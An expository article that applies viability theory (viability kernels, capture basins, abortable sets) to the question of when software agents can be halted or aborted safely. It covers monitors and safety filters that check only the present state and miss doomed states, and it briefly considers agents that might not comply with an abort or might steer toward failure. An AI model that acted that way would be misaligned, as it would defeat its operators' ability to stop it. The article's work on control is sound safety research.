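# Viability kernels and controlled-invariant sets as a model of agents that can always be stopped safely

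## Why stopping an agent is not always safe

Viability theory and the theory of controlled invariance are closely related branches of mathematics about systems that must stay within limits. For example, an aircraft must stay above its stall speed, a fish stock above the level it needs to recover, and a chemical reactor below the temperature at which the reaction runs away. Both theories are used to find the starting conditions from which some course of action keeps the system within its limits forever. The set of all such conditions is the system's viability kernel. Engineers have computed sets of this kind for problems such as landing aircraft, and researchers have begun to apply the idea to software agents built on language models, which are programs that pursue a task by issuing commands, calling tools and reacting to the results.

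The mathematics is linked to such agents by the practical question of whether somebody can stop the agent at a given moment without doing damage. Stopping a pocket calculator is always safe, but whether many other activities can be stopped safely depends on the moment.

### Halting and aborting

Halting an agent means making sure that it takes no more actions, while aborting an activity means bringing it to a condition that people can safely leave alone. The two often coincide, so everyday speech uses "stop" for both.

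Halting an agent differs from aborting its task when, for example, software is driving a car at 100 km/h. Killing the software halts the agent, but the car travels another 28 metres in the next second with nobody steering. Aborting the drive takes further actions that a halted agent can't perform: steering while the car brakes and preferably reaching the hard shoulder, since a stationary car in a fast lane is also a hazard.

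Stopping a data migration at the wrong moment can destroy data. Suppose a program moves a million customer records from an old database to a new one, a thousand at a time. It reads each batch into memory, deletes it from the old database and then writes it to the new one. Writing before deleting would be safer, but not every migration script does this. If an operator kills the program between the deletion and the writing, a thousand records are lost, because the only copy was in the program's memory. Killing it half a second later, after the batch was written, would lose no records but would still leave them split between two databases, so a website that reads only the old one would turn some customers away.

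Older industries have long had to deal with stops that can cause harm. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) compares several of them, starting with the escalator, which has a red button anyone may press, although a needless stop can injure riders. In a process plant, an abrupt stop can cause the very release of material that the operators are trying to avoid, so they shut the plant down in a set order. On a railway, halting one train affects the others on the line. Perez also points out that the physics of braking fixes the time a train needs to stop, and no rule can shorten it. Regulators can instead act earlier, setting speed limits and minimum distances between trains so that the stop that is physically possible is still good enough, an idea that viability theory makes precise.

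Law for AI systems is less developed. The EU AI Act requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state", but it does not define a safe state. Of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies what an interruption must preserve or when operation may resume.

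### What the Singapore Consensus asks for

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, describes the goal more fully. It grew out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than a hundred contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society. A companion report on agents lists ten principles, including interruptibility, which requires that human operators can "safely pause, redirect, stop, and reverse" an agent's actions at any point and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so.

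Pausing an agent means halting it with the intention of resuming, and it is harmless only if everything around the agent can stay as it is until then. A chess program can pause for a week without harm, but a paused database migration may hold locks that keep everyone else out of the database. Redirecting the agent is often a better way to abort a task, because the agent is still running and the operator can tell it to finish the current batch and then stop.

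Reversing an agent's effects is a separate requirement from halting the agent. The companion report makes whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs responsible for both, with reversal required when necessary. One technique it cites, from Google Cloud, is the "undo stack", which groups an agent's actions into chunks that someone can reverse as a unit. A halted agent cannot undo its own actions, so something else must be running with the permissions to do so. Reversing a half-finished migration means running another migration in the opposite direction, which has dangerous moments of its own. Some effects cannot be undone at all, such as an email that a customer has already read. Aborting requires less than reversing. A car can abort a trip by pulling over safely, without going back over the distance it has driven.

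The hardest part of the definition is that the agent can be stopped safely at any point. If the agent has already entered a state with no safe way out, no operator can stop it safely. The requirement therefore restricts what the agent may do beforehand. The car must never go too fast to brake in time, and the migration must never hold the only copy of a record in memory. The clause about tampering concerns whether the agent goes along with a stop, which a theory of safe states does not settle.

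### States, controls and constraints

Making the restriction exact takes a small vocabulary, most of it from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics about steering systems.

The *state* of a system, written x, is everything about the agent and its surroundings that, together with the actions taken, determines what can happen next. For a car, the state has to include its speed, the grip of the road, and the positions of other cars. A photograph is not enough, because a parked car and a speeding one can look the same. For the migration, the state includes the contents of both databases and of the program's working memory. If the description leaves out the memory, the harmless moment and the disastrous one can look very similar.

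A *control*, written u, is an action available to whoever steers the system, or a rule for choosing such actions. Pressing the brake is a control, and so is the command to delete a batch. The available actions usually depend on the state. For example, a driver can't brake harder than the tyres grip. A control that is a rule, such as "if the gap is under fifty metres, brake", is also called a *policy*. In *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, Bertsekas (1972) proved that if a policy that varies with time can keep a system inside a region forever, so can a fixed policy that depends only on the current state.

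The *dynamics* describe how states follow one another. In continuous time they take the form

x′ = f(x, u),

where x′ is the rate at which the state changes. For a car heading towards a wall, with gap d and speed v, the dynamics are d′ = −v and v′ = −u, where u is the braking, anything from zero to the most the brakes can deliver. (Once the car stands still, v stays at zero.) In discrete time a successor function gives the next state from the present one:

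xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ).

A board game works like this, and so does the migration, which runs one command after another. Bertsekas adds a third argument to f, a disturbance, which represents whatever the controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind.

In these terms, halting means choosing the control "do nothing" from now on. The system's dynamics still apply. Without a driver, a car's v and d still follow the same equations, and a database without its migration program still receives customers' orders. Aborting means applying a sequence of controls that leads to a state in which doing nothing is harmless.

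Finally, the *constraint set* K consists of the states that somebody regards as acceptable, and the *failure set* is everything outside K. For the car, K might be the states in which the gap is not negative, i.e. the car is not inside the wall. Whether a stop is safe depends on the choice of K. In the migration, a stop between batches is fine if K means "every record still exists somewhere", but not if K means "every customer can log in". The mathematics takes K as given and provides no way to check whether it was the right choice.

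### Why a check on the present is not enough

A monitor that raises an alarm when the state leaves K can stay silent after a crash has become unavoidable. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with the wall 20 metres ahead, and the brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second in each second. From speed v, with maximum braking a, a car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, which here is 25 metres. The brakes work, and the monitor is silent because the gap is still positive, but the car will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second even if the driver brakes perfectly from this instant on.

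Such a state is *doomed*, meaning that it lies in K but no control can keep the system there. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, introduce their subject with a drawing of two states inside K. Every possible path from the first state leaves K in finite time. The second state has one path that stays in K and another that leaves. This second state is the normal case. It is safe only if someone keeps choosing well, so a judgment of its safety is incomplete unless it specifies the actions that follow.

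A stricter monitor would check each action before it happens. Suppose it simulates the next tenth of a second and forbids any action that leads to contact with the wall within that time. The car covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so the monitor forbids nothing until the wall is about 2 metres away. Full braking from there slows the car only from 20 metres per second to about 19 before it hits the wall.

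Approving an agent's commands one at a time has the same weakness. In the migration, deleting a batch is harmless only if the write follows. Suppose a reviewer approves the deletion, then becomes uneasy and kills the program before the write. The records are lost, even though the reviewer approved no forbidden command and stopped the agent as soon as doubts arose.

Looking further ahead helps, and three seconds would be enough for this car, but for some systems no finite look-ahead is enough. Bertsekas constructed a system whose state is a single number and in which, from certain states, the controller can stay in the permitted region for any finite number of steps but not forever. It needs a different control to last a thousand steps than to last a hundred. Under certain mathematical conditions, being able to stay for any finite number of steps does imply being able to stay forever. These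 conditions hold, for instance, whenever there are finitely many permitted states and actions.

Both theories require that x(t) lie in K at every future time t, even for a task that takes an hour, because a guarantee with a deadline allows a failure just after the deadline. For example, a plan that keeps the car clear of the wall for sixty seconds could still let it crash in the sixty-first. The requirement is less demanding than it sounds, because a parked car or a finished migration meets it without further action.

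### From Nagumo to viability theory

A requirement about the whole future looks impossible to verify. For a suitable set, though, it reduces to a test at each point of the set, thanks to a theorem that the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published in German in 1942. Menner and Lavretsky (2024), in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, made an English version because the paper underlies a popular family of methods for designing safe controllers. Take a closed set E (one that includes its own edge) and a continuous rule of motion x′ = f(x). From every point x of E, at least one solution stays in E for some time if and only if, for every positive ε, however small, E contains a point y and there is a time h between 0 and ε such that

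|(y − x)/h − f(x)| < ε.

Here (y − x)/h is the average velocity of a trip from x to y that takes time h. The condition requires that short trips within E can match the velocity at x arbitrarily closely. Loosely, the motion never points out of E. Only the edge of E needs checking, as *Temporal viability regulation for control affine systems* (2018) notes, since every direction is permissible from an interior point. A second theorem in Nagumo's paper extends such solutions for as long as the equation is defined.

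At the edge of K, the car's gap is zero. If the car is still moving there, the gap is shrinking at rate v, and braking cannot change that rate instantly, so K fails the theorem's test. A smaller set that excludes the states from which the car cannot avoid leaving K might pass. Finding the largest subset of K that passes is the central problem of the theory.

Nagumo's equation has no control input. Giuseppe Basile and Giovanni Marro added one in 1969, for linear systems x′ = Ax + Bu. Their controlled invariant subspaces are flat sets through the origin, such as lines and planes, in which some input can keep the state forever. A subspace V qualifies if AV ⊂ V + Im B, which means that the inputs can cancel any push out of V from the system's own motion. But a plane has no edge, so it cannot represent a wall or a speed limit. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target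 Sets and Target Tubes*, worked with bounded regions, one for each moment up to a final time, and had chemical plants and spacecraft re-entry in mind. Bertsekas removed the final time in a paper the following year. Jean-Pierre Aubin came to much the same problem from biology and the social sciences. As Aubin and colleagues tell it, viability theory began in 1976 as a mathematical translation of the title of biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity*. Chance became x′ ∈ F(x), where F(x) is the set of all velocities possible at x, and necessity became the requirement that x stay in K at every instant. Aubin's book *Viability Theory* followed in 1991, and its 2011 successor, which he wrote with Bayen and Saint-Pierre, applies the theory to landing aircraft and to a small autonomous submarine.

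## The largest set of states that can be kept safe forever

The viability kernel is the largest subset of K that passes Nagumo's test. School physics is enough to find it for one car and one wall.

### The braking parabola

On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car by at most a = 5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance v²/(2a) is then 10 metres at 10 m/s, 40 metres at 20 m/s and 90 metres at 30 m/s. A car doing 20 m/s at 30 metres from the wall will hit it at 10 m/s even under full braking. At 50 metres, the same car can still stop if the driver brakes fully within half a second.

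The kernel therefore consists of the states in which the gap is at least the stopping distance:

Viab(K) = {(d, v) : d ≥ v²/(2a)}.

With the gap on the horizontal axis and the speed on the vertical one, its boundary is a parabola lying on its side.

```
speed (m/s)
 30 |                                            *
 25 |     doomed                   *
 20 |              x    *
 15 |          *
 10 |    *                         kernel
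  5 |*
  0 *------------------------------------------------
    0    10        30   40                       90  gap (m)
```

The stars are points on the boundary, and the x is the car at 30 metres. Every state shown is in K, but from any state above the curve the car will hit the wall whatever it does. Under full braking, the state moves along a copy of this parabola, shifted sideways. The car stops before the wall if the copy is to the right of the boundary, hits the wall if it is to the left, and stops exactly at the wall if it starts on the boundary. Derajić (2026) works through the same example for a robot in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*.

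A state can be doomed even in a system without momentum. Aubin and Frankowska (1992), in *Set-Valued Analysis, Viability Theory and Partial Differential Inclusions*, give an example from economics in which the consumption x of a scarce good must stay between 0 and a cap b. Consumption grows in proportion to itself, and a price u reduces that growth, so x′ = ax − u. The price can rise or fall by at most c per unit of time. If a, b and c are all 1 and the price is currently zero, any consumption above 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, is doomed, because it will exceed the cap even if the price starts rising immediately at its maximum rate. The state has to include the price as well as the consumption, because a consumption of 0.7 is doomed at a price of zero but not at a price of 0.7.

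### Controlled-invariant sets and the kernel

The definitions are simplest for systems that move in steps, as software usually does. One example is an agent that rents cloud servers from a prepaid account that nobody tops up. Each server costs $10 an hour. Every hour the agent can add one server, keep the number the same, or shut one down. It cannot shut down two in the same hour, because each server has to transfer its work first. If the balance is b and n servers are running, an hour later the balance is b − 10n and the number of servers is n − 1, n or n + 1. The constraint set K consists of the states in which the balance is not negative.

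The cheapest way to wind down from n servers costs 10n + 10(n − 1) + … + 10 = 5n(n + 1) dollars, so the kernel is the set of states with b ≥ 5n(n + 1). With four servers, the agent needs at least $100. If it has only $90, it cannot avoid an overdraft. Even if it shuts down one server every hour, the balance falls to $50, $20 and $0, and the fourth hour's bill overdraws the account.

Let U(x) be the set of actions available in state x. In discrete time, a set C of states is *controlled invariant* if for every x in C there is an action u in U(x) such that the next state, f(x, u), is also in C. Choosing such an action at every step keeps the state in C forever. Continuous time has no next state, so the definition must cover the whole future directly. For every x in C, there must be a control u(·), which assigns an available action to each moment, such that x′ = f(x, u) has a solution starting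 at x with x(t) in C for all t ≥ 0.

K always has a largest controlled-invariant subset, which is the union of all its controlled-invariant subsets. This union is controlled invariant because each state in it belongs to at least one of the subsets, and some control keeps the system in that subset and therefore in the union. The same argument applies to any union of controlled-invariant sets, finite or infinite, in discrete or continuous time. The largest subset, called the kernel of K, may be empty. *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* (Aubin, 1999) calls a set with an empty kernel a *repeller*, since every path that starts in it leaves.

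The viability kernel can also be described more directly as the set V of states from which some control keeps the system in K forever. The two descriptions agree. If a path from x stays in K forever, so does the rest of the path from any later point, so every later point is also in V. The path therefore stays in V, which makes V controlled invariant. Any controlled-invariant subset of K lies inside V, because the system can stay in K forever from each of its states.

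Unlike their union, the intersection of two controlled-invariant sets need not be controlled-invariant, so checking safety requirements separately does not show that an agent can meet them all forever. Suppose the finance department requires that the balance never be negative, and the operations department requires that at least one server always be running. With two servers and $1,000, the agent can meet the first requirement forever by shutting down both servers, and the second by never shutting down the last one. It cannot meet both forever, because the money runs out. The state lies in both kernels, but the kernel of the combined constraint is empty.

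### One step at a time

In discrete time the kernel satisfies an equation that replaces the question about the whole future by a question about the next step:

Viab(K) = {x in K : f(x, u) is in Viab(K) for some u in U(x)}.

Suppose x is in the kernel. Then some control keeps the system in K forever, and after its first action the rest of that control keeps the system in K from the next state, so the next state is also in the kernel. Conversely, suppose x is in K and some action leads into the kernel. Taking that action, and then following a control that works from the new state, keeps the system in K forever. The empty set also satisfies the equation, so the equation alone does not determine the kernel. The kernel is the largest set that satisfies it. Many algorithms for computing kernels apply the equation repeatedly, starting from K.

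For a doomed state, the equation implies that every available action leads either straight out of K or to another doomed state. No later decision can save the account with $90 and four servers. The agent could have saved it only earlier, by not adding a server or by shutting one down. Failure follows in finite time whatever the agent does, but there may be no deadline that holds for all choices. Bertsekas gives an example of a system that can survive any finite number of steps but not forever. For continuous systems without controls, Aubin proves that any closed and bounded set of states outside the kernel has such a deadline, a single time by which every path from those states has been outside K.

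### The permitted-action map

For each state x in the kernel, the *permitted-action map* lists the actions that keep the system there:

R(x) = {u in U(x) : f(x, u) is in Viab(K)}.

In viability theory its usual name is the regulation map, and Aubin and colleagues describe providing such maps as the aim of the theory. For the cloud account with four servers running, it looks like this:

| Balance | Permitted actions |
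|---|---|
| below $100 | none, because the state is doomed |
| $100 to $139 | shut one down |
| $140 to $189 | shut one down or keep all four |
| $190 or more | shut one down, keep all four or add one |

Keeping all four, for example, costs $40 and leaves four servers that need $100 to wind down, so it requires at least $140 now.

If the system starts in the kernel and its policy always picks an action from R(x), the system stays in K forever. The proof is by induction. The first state is in the kernel by assumption. If the state x after k steps is in the kernel, the one-step equation guarantees that R(x) contains at least one action. The policy picks one, and by the definition of R the next state is also in the kernel. Since the kernel is part of K, the system never fails.

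The proof holds however the policy chooses among the permitted actions, whether at random, based on its entire history, or by picking the one that brings the balance closest to zero. The map is also no stricter than necessary, because any action it excludes leads out of the kernel, where no policy can rule out failure. The proof does assume that the true state is known, that f describes the system correctly, and that every action is checked. It also guarantees only the constraints that K describes, so a malicious agent confined to R can still waste the whole balance on idle servers, as long as it doesn't overdraw the account.

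Safe policies can therefore look very different. Some drivers brake early and gently, while others hold their speed until they reach the parabola and then brake as hard as they can. Aubin and Frankowska study a version of the second style called *heavy* evolution, in which the control changes as slowly as the constraints permit. In their price example, the regulator keeps the price constant until consumption reaches the kernel's boundary, then raises the price at the maximum rate. Consumption stops growing just as it reaches the cap.

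The size of the kernel does not determine how many actions the map permits in each state. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) compared two simple models of a running leg, one with a straight spring and one with a joint and a spring that twists. The state was how high the body rises between steps, measured as a share of its total energy, and the action was the angle at which the leg lands. They simulated a grid of 800 by 800 combinations of state and angle. Both legs had the same kernel, but the jointed leg had many more safe combinations. In an extreme case, each state in the kernel has just one permitted action. Only one policy would then stay in the kernel, and the slightest error could lead out of it, even if the kernel were large.

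### Some path or every path

A state belongs to the viability kernel of K if at least one path from it stays in K forever. A set is *invariant*, rather than viable, if every path that starts in it stays in it, whatever actions anyone chooses. The *invariance kernel* of K contains the states from which every path stays in K forever.

The viability kernel can be much larger than the invariance kernel. For the cloud account, the invariance kernel is empty, because even an agent that starts with a million dollars and no servers could add a server every hour until the money ran out. In the braking example, where the driver can brake but not accelerate, the invariance kernel contains only the states in which the car is standing still. A moving car a kilometre from the wall is in the viability kernel but not the invariance kernel, because the driver might never brake.

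Aubin and colleagues point out that the two kernels coincide in a deterministic system, where each starting state has exactly one possible future. With an agent in control, there are many possible futures, and which kernel is relevant depends on whether the agent can be trusted. A car in the viability kernel has a safe course available. That is reassuring if the driver is competent and well-meaning, but an agent that might make mistakes, or might want the system to fail, may not take that course. If nobody else can intervene, treating an untrusted agent's choices as disturbances to guard against, like gusts of wind, leads to the invariance kernel, which is often too small to be useful.

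The permitted-action map can be used to make the viability kernel invariant. If a mechanism outside the agent blocks every action not in R(x), the agent's available actions shrink from U(x) to R(x), and every remaining path from the kernel stays in it. A *safety filter* does this by checking each proposed action and replacing any that would lead out of a safe set. But it matters which actions are removed. Taking away the agent's permission to shut down servers would make every state with a running server doomed, even though it might look like a precaution.

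Another approach is to train the agent to avoid failure. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from numerical rewards, designers often subtract a penalty for failure and hope that it is large enough. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that for deterministic systems, under mild assumptions, some finite penalty is always large enough. With that penalty or any larger one, every optimal policy avoids failure from all states in the kernel, and no other safe policy does better at the original task. However, designers often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and the theorem concerns optimal policies, which training usually only approximates. A filter does not require the policy to be optimal or even good.

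### The tangency condition

In continuous time there is no next state to inspect, only a velocity. Whether a velocity keeps the system in a set C for the next instant depends on the shape of C near the current state, which Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi independently found a way to describe in the 1930s. The *contingent cone* to C at a point x consists of the velocities v with the following property. If the system moves from x in a straight line at velocity v for a short time h, it can end up outside C only by a distance that is negligible compared with h. In symbols,

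T_C(x) = {v : lim inf dist(x + hv, C)/h = 0 as h → 0+},

where dist is the distance to the nearest point of C. The "lim inf" means that the ratio need only approach zero along some sequence of ever shorter times. At an interior point of C the cone contains every velocity. At a point on a straight edge it contains those that point inward or along the edge, and at an outward corner only a wedge of them. If C is a single point, only the velocity zero qualifies.

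Nagumo's condition on short trips within a set is the same as requiring that f(x) belong to T_C(x) at every x in C. Aubin proves that this is sufficient by adapting Euler's method, the simplest way of solving a differential equation on a computer. The adapted method takes a short straight step h·f(x) from x, which may land slightly outside C, then moves to the nearest point of C and repeats. Because the velocity f(x) lies in the cone T_C(x), each correction is small compared with the step, so the path comes closer to obeying x′ = f(x) as the steps get shorter. By a standard theorem, there is a limiting path that obeys the equation exactly, and it stays in C because C is closed.

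The theorem guarantees only that at least one solution stays in C. For example, the equation x′ = 2√|x|, started at x = 0, has one solution that stays at zero forever and another, x = t², that leaves immediately. The set of numbers that are zero or less therefore satisfies Nagumo's condition, but a system obeying this equation may still leave it. Viability and invariance can thus differ even when there is no control to choose. For closed sets, they coincide whenever each starting state has a unique solution, as it does if f does not change too abruptly.

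With a control, the condition needs only one suitable velocity at each point. Under conditions that rule out certain pathologies, Aubin and Frankowska state that a closed set C is controlled invariant exactly when, for every x in C, some action u in U(x) satisfies

f(x, u) ∈ T_C(x).

The actions that satisfy this condition make up the continuous-time permitted-action map of C. Invariance requires every available velocity to lie in the cone, again provided the dynamics do not change too abruptly.

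The braking parabola passes the test, but only under full braking. On the parabola, the safety margin d − v²/(2a) is zero, so it must not decrease. Since d′ = −v and v′ = −u, the margin changes at the rate −v + vu/a, which is negative unless the car brakes fully (u = a). Where the car is moving and the margin is positive, any amount of braking passes, including none.

The pathologies have to do with edges. In continuous time, a union of infinitely many closed sets need not be closed. For example, the intervals from 1/2 to 1, from 1/3 to 1, from 1/4 to 1 and so on together contain every number between 0 and 1 except 0 itself. A set without its edge is useless for the tangency test. Every point of an open set is an interior point, so an open set passes under any dynamics, even if the system is about to leave it. Aubin and Frankowska therefore assume four things about the system:

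- If a sequence of states and a sequence of actions available in them both converge, the limiting action is available in the limiting state.
- The function f is continuous.
- The velocities available in each state form a convex set, so that any mixture of two available velocities is available too.
- The system's speed, and the size of the available actions, grow at most in proportion to the size of the state (plus a constant), so the system cannot run off to infinity in finite time.

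Under these conditions, the viability kernel of a closed set K is closed, and it is the largest closed subset of K that passes the tangency test. Derajić's robot, which can accelerate and reverse as well as brake, meets all four conditions. A car that stays put once it has stopped violates the second condition when it comes to rest, but this system is simple enough that we can calculate the parabola directly.

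The third condition is the least obvious. Without it, the kernel can be missing part of its edge, as an example with a heater shows. Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and the desired one. The heater is either on or off, so x rises or falls by one degree a minute and never stays constant. Discomfort accumulates at the rate x², and the owner will tolerate only a fixed total. K requires that the remaining allowance never be negative. If any allowance is left when x = 0, the heater can make it last forever by switching on and off ever faster, so that the temperature swings keep shrinking. If none is left, even the smallest swing makes the allowance negative. The kernel therefore contains every state with x = 0 and a positive allowance, however small, but not the state with x = 0 and zero allowance. If the heater had intermediate settings, it could hold the temperature exactly,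 and the kernel would include that state too.

A rule that restricts actions only at the edge is also hard to use in practice because, as Derajić notes, it lets the system approach the edge at full speed. If a controller makes a decision every tenth of a second and the car is doing 20 m/s at 41 metres from the wall, one metre inside the kernel, the tangency test permits coasting. A tenth of a second later the gap is 39 metres and the car can no longer stop in time. The discrete-time map, calculated for steps of a tenth of a second, avoids this mistake. It permits coasting at 42 metres, but requires braking of about 2.5 m/s² at 41 metres and the full 5 m/s² at 40 metres. Another common remedy is a *control barrier function*, which combines a measure of the safety margin with a limit on how fast that margin may shrink, and this limit tightens as the system nears the edge.

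### Inevitable collision states

In robotics, an inevitable collision state is one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever path the robot follows, given the dynamics of the robot and of any fixed or moving obstacles (Fraichard and Asama, 2004, *Inevitable collision states*). If K is the set of collision-free states, the inevitable collision states are exactly those outside the viability kernel. They consist of the states already in collision and the doomed states.

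The parabola is correct for a wall that blocks the whole road. If the obstacle is small, a car that is too close to stop may still be able to swerve around it, so the doomed region depends on steering as well as braking. If the obstacle is moving, the region also depends on the relative motion, and a robot can be unable to avoid a collision even at a distance that looks safe.

The doomed region can also look nothing like the obstacles. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, describes a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors. If the plane cannot turn round or find another exit, every state inside the cave may be doomed, however far the plane is from the nearest rock. So may every state outside from which the plane can no longer avoid flying in. LaValle knew of no practical way to tell accurately whether a state is doomed. *Safe Motion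 using Viability Kernels* addresses this difficulty by adapting an algorithm from viability theory, on the grounds that most earlier approximations were either too cautious or gave no proper guarantee. With moving obstacles, the method achieves safety forever only in two special cases.

Unlike the plane, a car with no reverse gear in a dead-end alley is not in an inevitable collision state, because it can stop and stay where it is. It is still trapped in the ordinary sense, since it will eventually hit something if it keeps moving. LaValle notes that for systems with no momentum, which stop as soon as nobody drives them, the only inevitable collision states are the collisions themselves.

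## When being able to stay safe means being able to stop

An agent that stays in the viability kernel always has some course of action that prevents failure. Concluding that somebody can also stop it safely at every step takes three more premises: K rules out all the harm that matters, the state includes everything that persists after the agent stops, and anyone who can keep a system in K forever can also stop it. The first two depend on how the modeller chooses K and the state, but the third is a mathematical claim that is false in general.

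### What K and the state can miss

A system can pass through harmful states and still end in a good one. Hellmann, Schultz and colleagues (2015), in *Survivability of Deterministic Dynamical Systems*, illustrate this with a cartoon of a penguin skiing down a mountain. A penguin that falls over a cliff will very probably still reach the goal, but sliding on its back. In a model that tracks only its position, this run is a success, so the modeller has to mark the cliff as undesirable by hand. Hellmann and colleagues likewise require a minimum amount of carbon on land at all times in their model of the Earth's carbon cycle. Without that constraint, the model allows the land to lose nearly all its carbon and recover later, although in reality society would collapse in the meantime.

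Aborting can also be costly in ways that K does not cover. The agent that rents cloud servers from a prepaid account can have 446 running on a balance of $1 million and still be in the kernel, because it can shut down one server every hour without overdrawing the account. But by the time the last one is off, it will have spent $996,810. An owner who wants to keep most of the money needs a smaller K.

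The state is incomplete if two situations that look the same in the model can develop differently after the agent has stopped. Suppose an agent schedules the deletion of some backups for midnight, and an operator stops the agent at noon, but the deletion still goes ahead. Unless the state includes the list of scheduled jobs, the situation at noon looks the same in the model as one in which nothing more will happen. Emails in an outgoing queue and instructions that the agent has given to other agents can cause the same problem.

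### A safe flight that cannot end

Now suppose that K and the state are both complete. An aircraft is in the air, tankers refuel it whenever necessary, and every runway is closed. K consists of the states in which the aircraft has not crashed. The pilot can keep flying forever, so every airborne state is in the kernel, but the pilot can never land. If an autopilot is flying the aircraft and someone switches it off, the aircraft crashes.

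A state can be in the viability kernel even if shutting the agent down there is unsafe, because the kernel requires only that some control keep the system in K. That control may have to act forever, and shutting the agent down removes it. A safe shutdown requires a state from which the system stays in K without control.

Let u₀ be the action "do nothing". The *rest set* S contains the states in which doing nothing is safe from now on:

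S = {x in K : the system stays in K forever if the control is always u₀}.

The *abortable set*, Capt(K, S), contains the states from which some control brings the system into S in finite time without leaving K on the way. In viability theory, it is called the capture basin of S.

For the aircraft, S is the set of states in which it is parked. With every runway closed, no airborne state is abortable. For the cloud account, S is the set of states with no servers running, because servers keep costing money after the agent halts. For the migration that deletes each batch of records before writing it to the new database, let K be the set of states in which every record exists somewhere. When the only copy of a batch is in the program's memory, the state is outside S, because killing the program would lose the records. The state is still abortable, because the program can write the batch and then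 halt. If the program instead writes each batch before deleting it, every state it passes through is in S, so an operator can safely kill it at any time.

The abortable set also depends on who carries out the abort. If the operators' plan is to kill the agent and let a backup program finish the job, only the backup's actions count. A backup that has no permission to write to the new database can't save anything, and one that takes over after the agent's memory has gone can't save the batch that was in it. (Whether an agent would obey an instruction to abort is a separate question.)

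### Abortability as an invariance property

The three sets are nested:

S ⊆ Capt(K, S) ⊆ Viab(K).

A state in S is abortable because the system reaches S in zero steps. An abortable state is in the kernel because some control keeps the system in K until it reaches S, and doing nothing after that keeps it in K forever.

The step from the capture basin to the kernel also works for other targets. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) states it for any target inside K in which some control can keep the system forever. *A Method to Construct Viability Kernels for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Turriff and Broucke) uses it to calculate kernels by hand. Its target is the set of states in which the system has stopped moving towards danger and some control can keep it from starting again. Reaching such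 a target guarantees safety, but the control may have to keep working afterwards. An operator can therefore learn about shutdown from a capture basin only if the target is a rest set.

The abortable set is also controlled invariant, which is easiest to prove in discrete time. From a state in S, doing nothing keeps the system in K forever. This remains true from the next state onward, so the next state is also in S. From an abortable state outside S, some control reaches S without leaving K. After the first action of that control, the system is still in K and the remaining actions lead to S, so the next state is also abortable.

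*Always-abortable behavior*, which never leaves the abortable set, is therefore the same kind of requirement as staying in the kernel, and a safety filter can enforce it in the same way. The filter now permits an action u in state x only if f(x, u) is in Capt(K, S). However, an agent restricted to these actions may still postpone the abort forever. To carry out an abort, the operator needs a rule that brings the system closer to S, for example by always reducing the number of steps needed to reach it.

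States that are in the kernel but not abortable form a trap. Suppose x is one of them. Some action keeps the system in the kernel, but it cannot lead to an abortable state, since x would then be abortable too. The system therefore remains in the trap for as long as it stays in K. An agent that leaves the abortable set cannot return without failing on the way. A monitor that checks only whether the state is in the kernel would raise no alarm.

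Both sets satisfy the same one-step equation:

D = S ∪ {x in K : f(x, u) is in D for some u in U(x)}.

The abortable set is the smallest solution, because any solution contains S, and therefore also the states in K that can reach S in one step, then those that can reach it in two, and so on. The kernel is the largest solution, because every solution is controlled invariant. The trap is the set of states that are in the kernel but not in the abortable set.

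### When the two sets coincide

The trap is empty if no path can stay in K outside S forever (in Aubin's term, if K without S is a repeller). To see why, take any state in the kernel but outside S. Some path from it stays in K forever. Since this path can't stay outside S forever, it enters S without having left K, so the state is abortable.

Under this condition, the one-step equation has only one solution. Aubin and Lesne's *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes* gives the corresponding result for continuous time. Under technical assumptions, the capture basin is the only closed subset of K that contains the target and has two properties. From each of its states outside the target, some path stays in the set for at least a short time, and no path enters the set from elsewhere in K.

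A finite fuel supply is one way to meet the condition. Suppose the aircraft has f units of fuel, no tanker to refuel it and an open runway d steps away. Each step in the air burns one unit, whether the aircraft flies towards the runway, flies away from it or circles. K requires that the fuel never go below zero. Once the aircraft lands, it burns no fuel, so the states with d = 0 form the rest set.

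Landing takes at least d units of fuel, so the abortable set is f ≥ d. An airborne aircraft can take at most f steps without leaving K, so K without S is a repeller. The kernel is therefore also f ≥ d. With six units of fuel and the runway four steps away, the crew can hold for two steps. After that, the only permitted action is to fly towards the runway, because holding for a third step would leave three units of fuel for a journey that needs four.

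If there is a second runway, the crew can work out the abortable set for each runway and take the union, because they need only one way to stop. Aubin notes that the capture basin of a union of targets is the union of their capture basins. Constraints do not combine this way, since a system may be able to meet each of two constraints forever but not both at once.

The cloud account also meets the repeller condition, since every running server costs money and nobody adds money to the account. An agent that can earn its own running costs may not meet the condition. If it doesn't, it won't necessarily stop eventually, so its designers have to check separately that it can still stop.

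The repeller condition is sufficient but not necessary. A driver approaching a wall could cover half the remaining gap every ten seconds, always slowing down but never stopping. This path stays in K but outside the rest set S forever, so K without S is not a repeller. Every state in the car's kernel is still abortable, because the driver can brake to a standstill instead.

Even where the two sets coincide, somebody still has to choose to abort. Aubin and Lesne define a stricter set, the *absorption basin*, from which every path reaches the target without leaving K first. For the aircraft, it contains no airborne states, because a pilot could circle until the fuel ran out. If nobody trusts the agent to choose well, and no filter or backup can overrule it, the task is guaranteed to end safely only from states in the absorption basin.

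### How long an abort may take

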